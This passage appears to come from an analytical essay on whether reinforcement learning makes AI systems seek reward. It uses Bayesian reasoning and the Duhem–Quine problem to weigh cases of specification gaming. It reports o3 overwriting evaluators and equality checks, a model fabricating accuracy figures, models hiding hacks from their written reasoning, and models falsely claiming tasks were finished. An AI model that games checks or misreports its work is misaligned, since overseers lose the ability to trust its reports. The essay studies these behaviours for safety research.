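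Cotra (2022), in the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, proposed a way to gather evidence against the selection argument. Researchers would first show that a pretrained model can recognise the colour red. They would then choose a training procedure that should favour using this ability, such as rewarding the model for approaching red objects, and predict that the model would do something else, perhaps approach purple ones because that behaviour arises more naturally in training. Many successful predictions of this kind, across different domains, would probably change her view a lot.

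Such results would seriously weaken the case for predicting what training produces from what scores higher. We would learn less about motives from the opposite result, because a model that approaches red objects might be seeking reward or might just have learned to approach red objects.

### Agents that protect their motives

Turner gives another reason to doubt that capable agents will end up seeking reward. A robot that wants trash put away and understands its own training can foresee that pressing the reward button would make it want to press the button again, and that it would then put away less trash. So it leaves the button alone, much as a person might avoid an addictive drug.

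Turner illustrated the idea with an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for getting raspberries and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it pursue blueberries in future, it may stay out of the maze, and training then can't reinforce eating blueberries. Jacob Cannell objected that it would be strange for an agent to predict how a reward would change it but not use the same ability to get more reward. He argued that a sensible agent that plans ahead would take the blueberry unless it had some other reason not to. Turner replied that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing, and avoided them, long before they knew that brains had reward circuits.

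Both kinds of agent seem possible, but Turner's must already have a stable motive other than reward, understand what training will do to it and control which situations it encounters. Daniel Filan worried that training in a complicated environment would also reinforce trying new things in case they turn out to be good, which would lead agents towards the situations they are supposed to avoid. Turner thought agents would learn to exclude experiments that might change their values for the worse.

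Finnveden's distinction also matters here. An agent can avoid one conspicuous reward button. But if nearly every graded answer offers a little extra reward for pleasing the grader, the agent would have to forgo that reward repeatedly, and each update would favour the attempts in which it took the reward.

### Systems that plan

In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods. Model-free methods don't use a model of where each action leads. A model-based system predicts the consequences of its options and compares them, so it is easier to see how predicted reward could determine its choice.

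This restriction is serious because the systems that worry people most are the ones that plan. In answer to *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), Seth Herd quoted Turner's admission that he should have stated the scope "up-front". Herd argued that people learn with a model at least some of the time, and that smart agents trained by reinforcement will maximise reward even more than people do unless their designers take great care to prevent it.

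Turner has not conceded that planning systems in general seek reward. He writes in his essay that he had considered a few model-based designs and thought the main lessons carried over, although the design would affect which values develop. The dispute is partly about how much of a system's choice comes from searching for reward. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, searches through possible moves and evaluates the resulting positions with a network. Only the final win or loss would determine its move if its search were unlimited, but because the search is limited, the learned evaluations matter as well. Turner does not count such a system as optimising reward.

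A model-free training algorithm does not guarantee a model-free policy either. For example, a network with memory might repeatedly choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarded lever might change now and then. If the network receives its recent rewards as an input, a policy gradient can train it to switch levers after a run of failures. It will keep doing this after training ends and its parameters are fixed. The trained network adjusts its choices to evidence about reward, although the algorithm that trained it does no planning. But a simple rule such as "after five failures, try the other lever" could produce the same behaviour without any expectation of reward.

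Researchers can also change the algorithm. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) accepts a narrow version of Turner's thesis, that current methods do not *necessarily* produce a system that acts to maximise reward, but observes that reinforcement learning researchers are trying to build such systems. If a method reliably falls short of high reward, they have reason to look for another. This adds selection among training methods, which still favours high scores and leaves open which motive produces them.

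### What pretraining changed

Turner's objection about thoughts that have not occurred assumed that the agent starts out not knowing about reward. In his 2022 essay, he admitted that he had not yet analysed what happens when a pretrained language model enters reinforcement learning. He withdrew the argument in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (December 2025). It had held that reward-seeking would probably have to take hold early in training to become a system's main goal, and that systems wouldn't know about reward that early. Pretrained models already understand reward and may already produce thoughts about it, so reinforcement can strengthen those thoughts from the start.

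He gave other reasons for now considering reward-seeking more likely. Pretraining text contains the stereotype of a clever AI that always pursues its reward, and a model that sees itself as a clever AI may imitate it. It also seems easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

The withdrawal is narrow. Turner still holds that reward is not by definition a trained system's goal, and still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. He said that to prove him wrong, a system given standard training and no instruction to maximise reward would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

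That last requirement makes his prediction safer than a denial of the motive claim would be. A model that studies what its grader likes and openly caters to it chooses by expected reward, but it might never interfere with the signal. One commenter on the 2025 post thought that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 really "wants" to solve the task in some coding contexts, where "the task" is closer to what gets rewarded than to what people intend. The same commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could. Another commenter found it quite plausible that AIs would care about the literal reward, noting that people become addicted to drugs and that many would probably try stimulating their own reward systems if they could do it reliably.

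Few people in this debate deny that training favours behaviour that scores well, and many agree that accurate beliefs about the grader can help a system score higher where task and reward differ. They disagree about whether that advantage is frequent and large enough to overcome simpler habits and motives that training established earlier. Pretraining has weakened one reason for thinking that it isn't, but doesn't show how large the advantage is.

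Even if the argument succeeded, selection might favour a motive other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers a wider family of motives that stay close to whatever gets a system selected. A system might seek reward for a whole attempt, or only the return that follows its current action. It might also seek influence after deployment, and give up reward if that helped it get selected. When systems are selected for high reward, all of these motives can lead to the same actions, so Turner's point about everything that accompanies reward applies to them too.

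## How much one case of specification gaming should change a belief

If several motives lead to the same actions, we cannot tell from those actions which motive a system has. Usually, though, a system with one motive is somewhat more likely to act in a given way than a system with another. We can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much seeing that behaviour should change a belief about the motive.

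### The likelihood ratio

The rule is easiest to use in its odds form. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and an observation $E$,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}.$$

The left side is the odds after the observation, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. An observation that is almost certain under $H_1$ is no evidence for $H_1$ over $H_2$ if it is just as probable under $H_2$.

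Take a model that must write a program and pass some unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. The model special-cases the tests, so its program recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without calculating anything. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model that seeks reward would do this with probability 0.6, and that a model that only wants the task to look finished would do it with probability 0.5. Suppose also that no other kind of model is possible, and that our initial belief in reward-seeking is 10%. The odds are then 1 to 9 before the observation, and afterwards they are

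$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.6}{0.5} \approx 0.133,$$

which is a probability of about 12%. If the model had not special-cased the tests, the belief would have fallen to about 8%.

An observation with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 would raise the same 10% belief to about 47%. To make such an observation, researchers need a situation in which the two kinds of model would usually act differently. This is why, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change what a model believes its grader rewards.

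Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If they were 0.006 and 0.005, special-casing would be a hundred times rarer and probably much more memorable, but it would still raise the belief only to 12%. An ingenious exploit can make this easy to forget. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes asking OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program searched the running scoring code for the correct answer, which that code had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled the synchronisation the timer needed to measure the real running time.

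### The choice of rival

Real cases usually have more than two explanations. Add a model that tries to do what its user intends and special-cases tests only through an occasional misunderstanding. With invented numbers again:

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Probability of special-casing | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward | 10% | 0.6 | 22% |
| Wants the task to look finished | 40% | 0.5 | 74% |
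| Does what the user intends | 50% | 0.02 | 4% |

A single case now more than doubles the belief in reward-seeking and almost rules out the well-intentioned model. But it changes the odds between reward-seeking and another bad motive only by a factor of 1.2. The same case can therefore be strong evidence for reward-seeking over good intentions but almost no evidence for it over another bad motive.

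METR collected some evidence against misunderstanding. After o3 planned the graphics exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploits did match what the user wanted. METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners agent, which had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played. The ten answers make an innocent mistake unlikely for the graphics exploit, but either of the other two kinds of model could easily have given them.

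The hypothesis that a model wants its work to look finished has some support outside the worked example. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models stopping early on large tasks, claiming to have finished and playing down what they had skipped. The post calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and speculates that much of it comes from a jumble of motivations that did well in training, rather than from a single coherent goal. If a model is motivated in this way, it would be unsurprising for it to special-case a test.

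### The dispute of December 2025

By 2025, so many language models had exploited their tests that people began asking Turner whether this refuted his 2022 argument that reinforcement learning won't by default produce systems that primarily care about reward. He admits he nearly agreed and had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed. He then decided that the broad label "reward hacking" had misled him. His 2022 argument was about AIs that try to raise the reward signal for its own sake, but in almost all the cases researchers had observed, AIs had found unintended ways to produce high-scoring outputs. He suggests that few people would have thought the new cases counted against him if everyone had called them "specification gaming".

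This is largely right about the likelihood ratio. Hard-coding the answers to unit tests is nearly as probable for a system that cares about passing tests as for one that cares about reward. But Turner also described what researchers had observed as "basically pure specification gaming", and some of METR's cases don't fit that description well. In one, o3 replaced the function that evaluated its code with one that always reported success. In another, it redefined the equality operator so that any comparison between its output and the correct answer returned true. Both interfere with the process that computes the score, which is closer to tampering than to an unintended solution.

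One commenter raised a similar case: a model told to minimise a program's running time overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, as a camera would be, and that the model had not changed the function itself. The second commenter granted that there are probably edge cases. o3's replacement of the evaluator looks like one, since the evaluator is much harder to regard as an input.

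However, calling these cases tampering would not establish the motive. A model might also replace an evaluator to hide that its work is unfinished. METR adds that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations, so o3 was not increasing any actual reward. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that o3 learned to cheat in training and continued to do so on similar tasks.

Other commenters thought Turner's distinction mattered less than he did. The commenter who thought o3 really wants to solve the task called this optimising for reward "in some very weak sense", since o3 will try new things that training never explicitly rewarded. This commenter thought the evidence counted against pure reward optimisers but in favour of systems that are at least partly *fitness-seekers*, Redwood's term for systems that seek reward or something close to it.

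Another commenter asked what practical difference the distinction makes, reasoning that the weak and the true reward optimiser should mostly behave alike in deployment, where there will presumably be no reward signal to overwrite. One person replied that developers confident of having a true reward optimiser should put more effort into protecting the reward function, and that future systems may keep learning from reward after deployment.

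How much a case of gaming should change a belief depends largely on what "weak" means. One commenter uses "get reward" to mean doing things that would make the *untampered* reward function give a higher value. If that describes only what the system does, cases of gaming confirm it easily, but they should not change a belief about the system's motive. If it means that the system aims to satisfy whatever checks its work, it is a hypothesis about motive. Special-casing a test is still weak evidence for that hypothesis, because habit or a wish to look finished could also lead to it.

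### When a model writes about reward

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and they sometimes mention reward. Turner lists four ways to read a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a pattern from pretraining text in which AIs reason about reward. It may want reward as a means to something else, or it may value reward for its own sake, which Turner had argued against. A mention of reward supports the last reading only to the extent that such a mention would be less likely under the other three.

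*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* illustrates how hard it is to separate competing explanations of specification gaming. The researchers took checkpoints of o3 saved during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, and gave them a direct instruction that conflicted with a hint about which number would earn reward. Late checkpoints followed the hint more often than early ones, even when the researchers encoded it in an obscure programming language that is extremely hard to read. When the prompt warned that a person would review the reasoning behind any violation, the late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint, often after reasoning that the warning was probably a bluff.

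The researchers also varied the hint's label. The model followed the hint when the label was "reward" and increasingly when it was something like "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss". This is good evidence that the model doesn't simply act on any conspicuous hint, but it doesn't show why the model favours high scores. Some people had concluded from the reasoning that o3 just wanted reward on the current task. One of the researchers answered that "we can't tell what it is", because the reasoning was so long and convoluted that it could support nearly any interpretation, including that the model wanted reward as a means to some other goal.

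A model's reasoning text can also omit the grader when the grader matters. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Stated reasons also need not concern reward. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits by models that expose their reasoning, usually one that treated the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. One model invented the accuracy figures for a machine-learning report after noticing that the checker never loaded the underlying model. It reasoned that time was short and it should prioritise a valid submission. We would expect this reasoning from a model that aims to make its work look finished, but a reward-seeker might well write the same thing.

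### Why many cases need not add up

Weak evidence can accumulate. If observations are independent given each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains. Ten such cases, each with a ratio of 1.2, would have a combined ratio of about 6 and would raise a 10% belief to 41%. Twenty would raise it from 10% to 81%.

Cases of gaming are rarely independent in this way. Once a model has special-cased one test, we should expect it to special-case the next similar test whatever its motive, so the second case has a likelihood ratio close to 1. METR saw o3 exploit the scoring in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Those runs show that o3 games that task reliably, but together they provide little more evidence about its motive than a single run would.

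Varied cases are stronger evidence than similar ones because a phenomenon that appears in many research settings is more likely to be real than one that replicates only in particular circumstances. *Combining support for hypotheses over heterogeneous studies with Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2023) describes this as the usual rationale. The boat, the flipped Lego block and o3's equality operator differ so much that together they are good evidence that gaming is a general phenomenon. But their variety doesn't make them evidence about motive if each case is about as probable on the rival hypothesis.

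Lists of examples are also weak evidence of how often specification gaming happens. Krakovna and colleagues assembled their 60 or so cases from earlier lists and contributions from other researchers. Such lists include only agents that gamed their specifications. They leave out agents that did the task properly or got stuck, and would also leave out EleutherAI's difficulty in getting models to cheat. Suppose researchers carry out 100,000 training runs. If one run in 100 produces gaming, there will be about 1,000 cases to collect, and if one in 1,000 does, there will be about 100. Either number is more than enough to fill a list of 60, so the list shows that gaming happens but is almost no help in working out which rate is right.

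Rates of specification gaming also depend heavily on the tasks. METR found gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its broader task set, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench tasks, though those tasks may also have been harder. The measured rate also depends on how researchers look for cases. METR first picked out RE-Bench runs with implausibly high scores. When its staff read every run in the affected groups of tasks, they found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed. A collection of successful exploits would have left out those attempts and made gaming look more effective than it was.

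Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, for similar reasons. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers gave great weight to the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The work lost credibility after Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers and found that the trainers had been cueing him.

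Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study which reported that models playing chess against a strong program often hacked the game. The study's definition of hacking included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. They object that such a move could just be a bad one, but they accept the claim for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

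### A study with a comparison group

A comparison group can do what a list cannot, because it shows how often gaming occurs when the supposed cause is absent. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four models that had undergone reinforcement learning for reasoning with the models from which developers had trained them. They used eight settings, three of which they class as coding:

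| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a link for rating the service from hostile customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Telling the user to ignore an email about a replacement email assistant more often than one about a replacement Slack assistant |
| Sales | Recording invalid sales to reach a quota |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt identifies as high-scoring |
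| Multiple choice, choice of action | Choosing a misaligned action that the prompt links to high reward |
| Data entry (coding) | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Easy programming problems (coding) | Submitting code that passes every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Hard programming problems (coding) | The same, with harder problems |

The model with reasoning training gamed more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. Averaged across models, gaming increased in all but one setting. It rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301% in the coding settings.

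If reasoning training had no effect and each pair were equally likely to go either way, gaming would increase in all four pairs one time in sixteen. If the training does encourage gaming, the probability might be 0.9, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 14. That is much stronger evidence than a single exploit can provide. But the pairs are not fully independent. The smallest increase came from the OLMo pair, whose earlier model had already learned to imitate reasoning from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two of the other trained models. The later OLMo model was also trained with direct preference optimisation, so reinforcement learning was not the only difference within the pair.

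Ability is a more serious confound. The earlier models had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, where a model that gets stuck cannot cheat. Greater ability could therefore raise the rate of gaming even if the newer models were no more inclined to game, and this explanation also predicts an increase in all four pairs.

Thaman's benchmark provides a partial check, because it compares two models of similar ability on tasks that have honest solutions. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from the same pretrained model, did so in 13.9%. Their success rates were 77.8% and 81.2%, so a difference in general ability is a poor explanation for the gap, though R1-Zero might still be better at spotting exploits. Thaman calls the comparison observational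 and stresses that the models differ in all of their training after pretraining. Both studies use DeepSeek-V3 as a baseline, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated comparisons would be.

These results support the forecasting rule more than the other three claims about reward maximisation. Someone who asked what automatic graders reward would have expected training against them to make models exploit checks more often. But the results support the rule only as a comparative forecast. Applied on its own, it predicts gaming in all eight settings, yet most of them had at least one model that rarely gamed.

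The results provide little evidence about the training claim, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did not measure reward during training and no training update depended on these settings. The results cannot show whether the models had earned reward from similar exploits or had picked up a general style of reasoning that makes exploits more likely. They also provide no evidence about the performance claim, which concerns scores under training conditions.

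The difference between coding and non-coding settings is weak evidence about the motive claim. Developers had trained all the later models on mathematics and coding problems. Habits learned from those problems would show up mostly in coding, whereas a general desire for reward should raise gaming more evenly across settings. But gaming also increased outside coding, which suggests that narrow coding habits don't fully explain the increase. The gap in ability may also have exaggerated the increase in coding.

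Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much six frontier models reasoned before acting. More reasoning should increase gaming if it is deliberate, and reduce it if it is an impulse that the models would reject on reflection. All six gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three, and every model gamed less in at least one setting. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at high effort, which is hard to reconcile with a purely deliberate pursuit of reward.

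## Auxiliary assumptions and where to put the blame

The forecasting rule predicted gaming in every setting that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used, so it was wrong about the models that rarely gamed. Reward may shape behaviour less strongly than the prediction assumed. Alternatively, the models may have overlooked the exploit, or their developers may never have rewarded anything like it. We can't tell from the failed prediction which of these explanations is right.

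Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, only a group of them. The philosopher W. V. Quine later wrote that hypotheses face observation "as a corporate body", a phrase that the psychologist Gershman (2019) quotes. If $C$ is a core assumption, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are the auxiliary assumptions needed to derive a prediction from it, and $P$ is the prediction, then

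$$(C \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow P, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \neg P \Rightarrow \neg(C \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n).$$

When $P$ fails, at least one member of the group is false. A defender can keep $C$ forever without contradiction by giving up one of the others each time. Gershman points out that this habit, which psychologists commonly regard as a flaw in human reasoning, can also lead to discoveries. Astronomers found Neptune because they kept Newton's theory and explained the odd motion of Uranus by an unseen planet.

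### What a prediction from reward takes for granted

We can take the core assumption behind predictions from reward to be that training produces the highest-scoring behaviour when it can. This restates the forecasting rule as a claim that can be true or false. To predict what a particular system will do, we need at least six auxiliary assumptions as well.

| Auxiliary assumption | Usual revision after a surprise | Independent check |
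|---|---|---|
| The reward applied is the one intended | The code had a bug, or the run rewarded something else as well | Recompute the reward for saved attempts, or repeat the run without the suspected fault |
| The policy tried the better behaviour | It never came across it | Search the training records, or demonstrate the behaviour and see whether training keeps it |
| Training ran long enough | It would have got there eventually | Continue the run and see whether the behaviour becomes more common |
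| The test resembles training | The system had never met such a situation | Vary the training situations and leave the reward alone |
| The starting model had no strong contrary habit | Pretraining left a habit that the reward couldn't overcome | Measure the habit before reinforcement, or repeat the run from another starting model |
| The measurement is sound | The evaluators misjudged what the system was doing | Compare it with a policy whose behaviour is known, and read the transcripts |

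Each of the six revisions is sometimes correct. A check is independent if it could show that the revision is wrong. Suppose the CoastRunners agent had finished the race instead of circling. Someone might say that it can't have found the lagoon, because otherwise it would have circled. That argument defends the core assumption by assuming it. A record of the boat's movements during training would be an independent check, since it might show that the boat had circled hundreds of times and then stopped.

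Some of these assumptions are vaguer than they look. For example, the policy with two switches had tried the better behaviour, but not often enough for training to favour it. The assumption that training ran "long enough" is even vaguer, because a defender can always say that it needed more time. It becomes definite only if someone specifies the length of the run in advance or shows that the behaviour has stopped changing.

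*Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022) asks other alignment researchers to state assumptions of this sort openly. Shimi worried less that people would dispute these assumptions than that they would never consider them. One is that a system's present range of behaviour is a good guide to its future behaviour. Shimi expects this to fail for systems that optimise strongly, because they make improbable states of the world probable. If so, the assumption that the test resembles training will be least reliable for the most capable systems.

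Researchers have also begun to measure directly what a training run favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. Such measurements could show whether a run favoured the expected behaviour at all, which is hard to tell from the finished model.

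### Agents that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. With enough training levels and time, existing algorithms learned to play close to optimally.

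Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

The agents were still competent. Langosco and colleagues count it as a capability failure if an agent dies or gets stuck, and as *goal misgeneralisation* if it misses the coin but still reaches the end. More generally, goal misgeneralisation means that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its reward was meant to teach.

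Someone who expected the agents to seek the coin, because only the coin had ever been rewarded, must give up at least one of the assumptions behind that prediction. Most of the auxiliary assumptions seem to hold here. The reward was very simple, and the agents had collected coins throughout training, had trained long enough to play the training levels well, and had no pretraining from which to inherit a habit. But running to the wall and seeking the coin earned the same reward on every training level, so reward gave training no basis for favouring either. The assumption that the test resembled training seems the most likely to be false.

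There is good independent evidence for blaming the coin's placement in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which researchers varied where the coin could appear during training. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level went on to find coins anywhere in a level, though the reward was still for the coin alone. If the original agents had ignored the coin because they couldn't learn to look for it, for example, spreading the coins out should not have helped.

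The training and performance claims aren't to blame, because running right was close to the best any policy could do on the original training levels, and the new levels had no part in training. The forecasting rule, however, didn't predict that agents would run to the wall, because it couldn't choose between two behaviours with the same score. Strictly, it doesn't predict the success of the varied training either. The agents learned to look for coins everywhere, but a policy that searched only the last fifth of each level would have earned just as much in training.

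A later experiment supports the same point while keeping the reward and the training levels fixed. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) compares a standard agent with one that kept learning in the test levels without any reward information there. The second agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

The measurement in that paper is also easy to misread. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that runs right will often collide with a coin on the way. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the standard agent having learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Without the baseline, a defender of the core assumption could have read the 59% as a fairly strong interest in coins and cited it as a partial success.

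### A penalty on the wrong text

The designers of CoinRun knew exactly what they were rewarding, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run whose designers did not. The run was small and not part of any production model, and Google analysed it to estimate how training on written reasoning affects a model. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning.

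Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Over the course of training, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model left out of its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

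The model became less open about its shortcuts. Google had not meant to reward silence, but silence scored higher because the model risked the penalty only if it wrote about the shortcut it took. Someone who knew only what Google had intended might conclude instead that reward was a poor guide to the model's behaviour, or that the model had started to conceal things for reasons of its own.

It is easy to blame a failed prediction on a bug, so Google's comparison matters. In a similar run after Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking, but not that it caused the 26% increase in hack-like solutions, which might have happened anyway in a run with exploitable tasks.

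The reward applied can also differ from the one people have in mind when nothing has gone wrong. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, for example, the score for an attempt $\tau$ becomes

$$R(\tau) - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each word costs more the less likely the starting model was to write it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on openly available models in which adding this penalty had a surprising effect. The models learned to hack, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A plausible explanation is that the starting model would often have written honest-sounding reasoning and would seldom have written a plan to cheat, so the penalty made frankness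 expensive. Anyone who predicted from the task reward alone would have had no reason to expect it.

### Dividing the blame with probabilities

Logic doesn't determine how to distribute the blame, but probability theory can if we assign probabilities to our beliefs. The philosopher Jon Dorling published the best-known treatment in 1979, and a simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works.

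Suppose we give the core assumption a probability of 0.90 and the auxiliary assumption 0.60, and treat the two as independent. If both are true, the prediction cannot fail. If at least one is false, the particular failure we observed had a probability of 0.05.

| | Belief before | Probability of the failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core true, auxiliary true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Core true, auxiliary false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
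| Core false, auxiliary true | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.023. After the failure, the probability of the core assumption is 0.018/0.023, or 0.78, and that of the auxiliary is 0.003/0.023, or 0.13. Nearly all the blame goes to the auxiliary because it was the weaker assumption, not because anyone was dogmatic.

If a check before the experiment had raised the auxiliary's probability to 0.95, the same failure would reduce the core's probability from 0.90 to 0.31, and the auxiliary's only to 0.66. A failed prediction therefore counts much more heavily against the core when researchers have confirmed the auxiliaries beforehand.

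Predictions from reward depend on several auxiliary assumptions at once, which further protects the core hypothesis. If six independent assumptions each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all hold is only 0.53. A failed prediction then lowers the probability of the core hypothesis from 0.90 to 0.81. If each assumption instead has a probability of 0.99, the same failure lowers it to 0.34. Fairly high confidence in each assumption is therefore not enough to make the prediction a severe test.

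### What the rivals predicted

The worked example gives the failure the same probability whenever at least one assumption is false. That is a substantial simplification. Let $c$ and $a$ be the initial probabilities of the core and the auxiliary. Let $r$ be the probability of the failure when only the core is false, divided by its probability when the auxiliary is false. Then the odds on the core after the failure are

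$$\frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1}{1 + r\,\dfrac{a}{1-a}}.$$

The ratio $r$ measures how well rivals to the core predict the failure without any help from a false auxiliary. It can matter more than the initial probabilities. With the core at 0.90 throughout, the results are:

| Auxiliary before | $r$ | Core after | Auxiliary after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
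| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The two rows with $r = 0.02$ are Dorling's own figures for an episode in astronomy. Observations suggested that the moon was gradually speeding up, and Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained it. Astronomers considered this a great triumph. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, which turned the same observations into evidence against the theory. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and gave up the assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

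Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that this was reasonable because nearly all the serious rivals to Newton's theory had the same trouble with the moon. Dorling estimates that a typical astronomer should have given only about 2% of their total belief in rival theories to those that would have produced roughly the right effect. With so few good alternatives, even an auxiliary assumption that began with a probability of 0.99 takes most of the blame.

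Dorling thinks the reverse is usually true in the social sciences, because it is easy to find plausible rival theories that predict the result that contradicts the theory under test. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Most other theories predicted that living standards would rise, so blaming an auxiliary assumption could do little to save Marx's theory.

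Predictions from reward look closer to Marx's position than to Newton's. Someone who thinks that networks pick up whatever simple behaviour happened to accompany reward could have given running to the wall a high probability before seeing CoinRun. In the last row of the table, which illustrates such a case, the rival makes the failure ten times as probable as a false auxiliary does, and the core's probability falls to 0.36 even though the auxiliary was doubtful from the start. But the rival must have made that particular behaviour probable. The view that networks pick up some habit or other would fit almost any result, so its $r$ would be small for any particular one.

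Philosophers have argued over the same ratio. In 2001 Michael Strevens proposed a general formula for dividing the blame, which isolates the effect of learning that the core and the auxiliary are not both true. It gives the results in the rows with $r = 1$. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that the formula rests on a much stronger idealisation than it appears to, and that this oversimplifies the problem. The table lends their objection some support. When the auxiliary's probability is 0.60, changing $r$ alone changes the core's probability from 0.90 to 0.36, and the formula does not take $r$ into account.

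The assumption of independence can also fail. Dorling adopts it partly to keep the analysis manageable, and thinks that defining the auxiliary carefully can usually make the assumption true. In the case of training, however, someone who believes that reward strongly shapes behaviour may also believe that reward easily overcomes habits from pretraining. If so, doubting one of these claims should make them less confident in the other.

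### Whether the arithmetic settles anything

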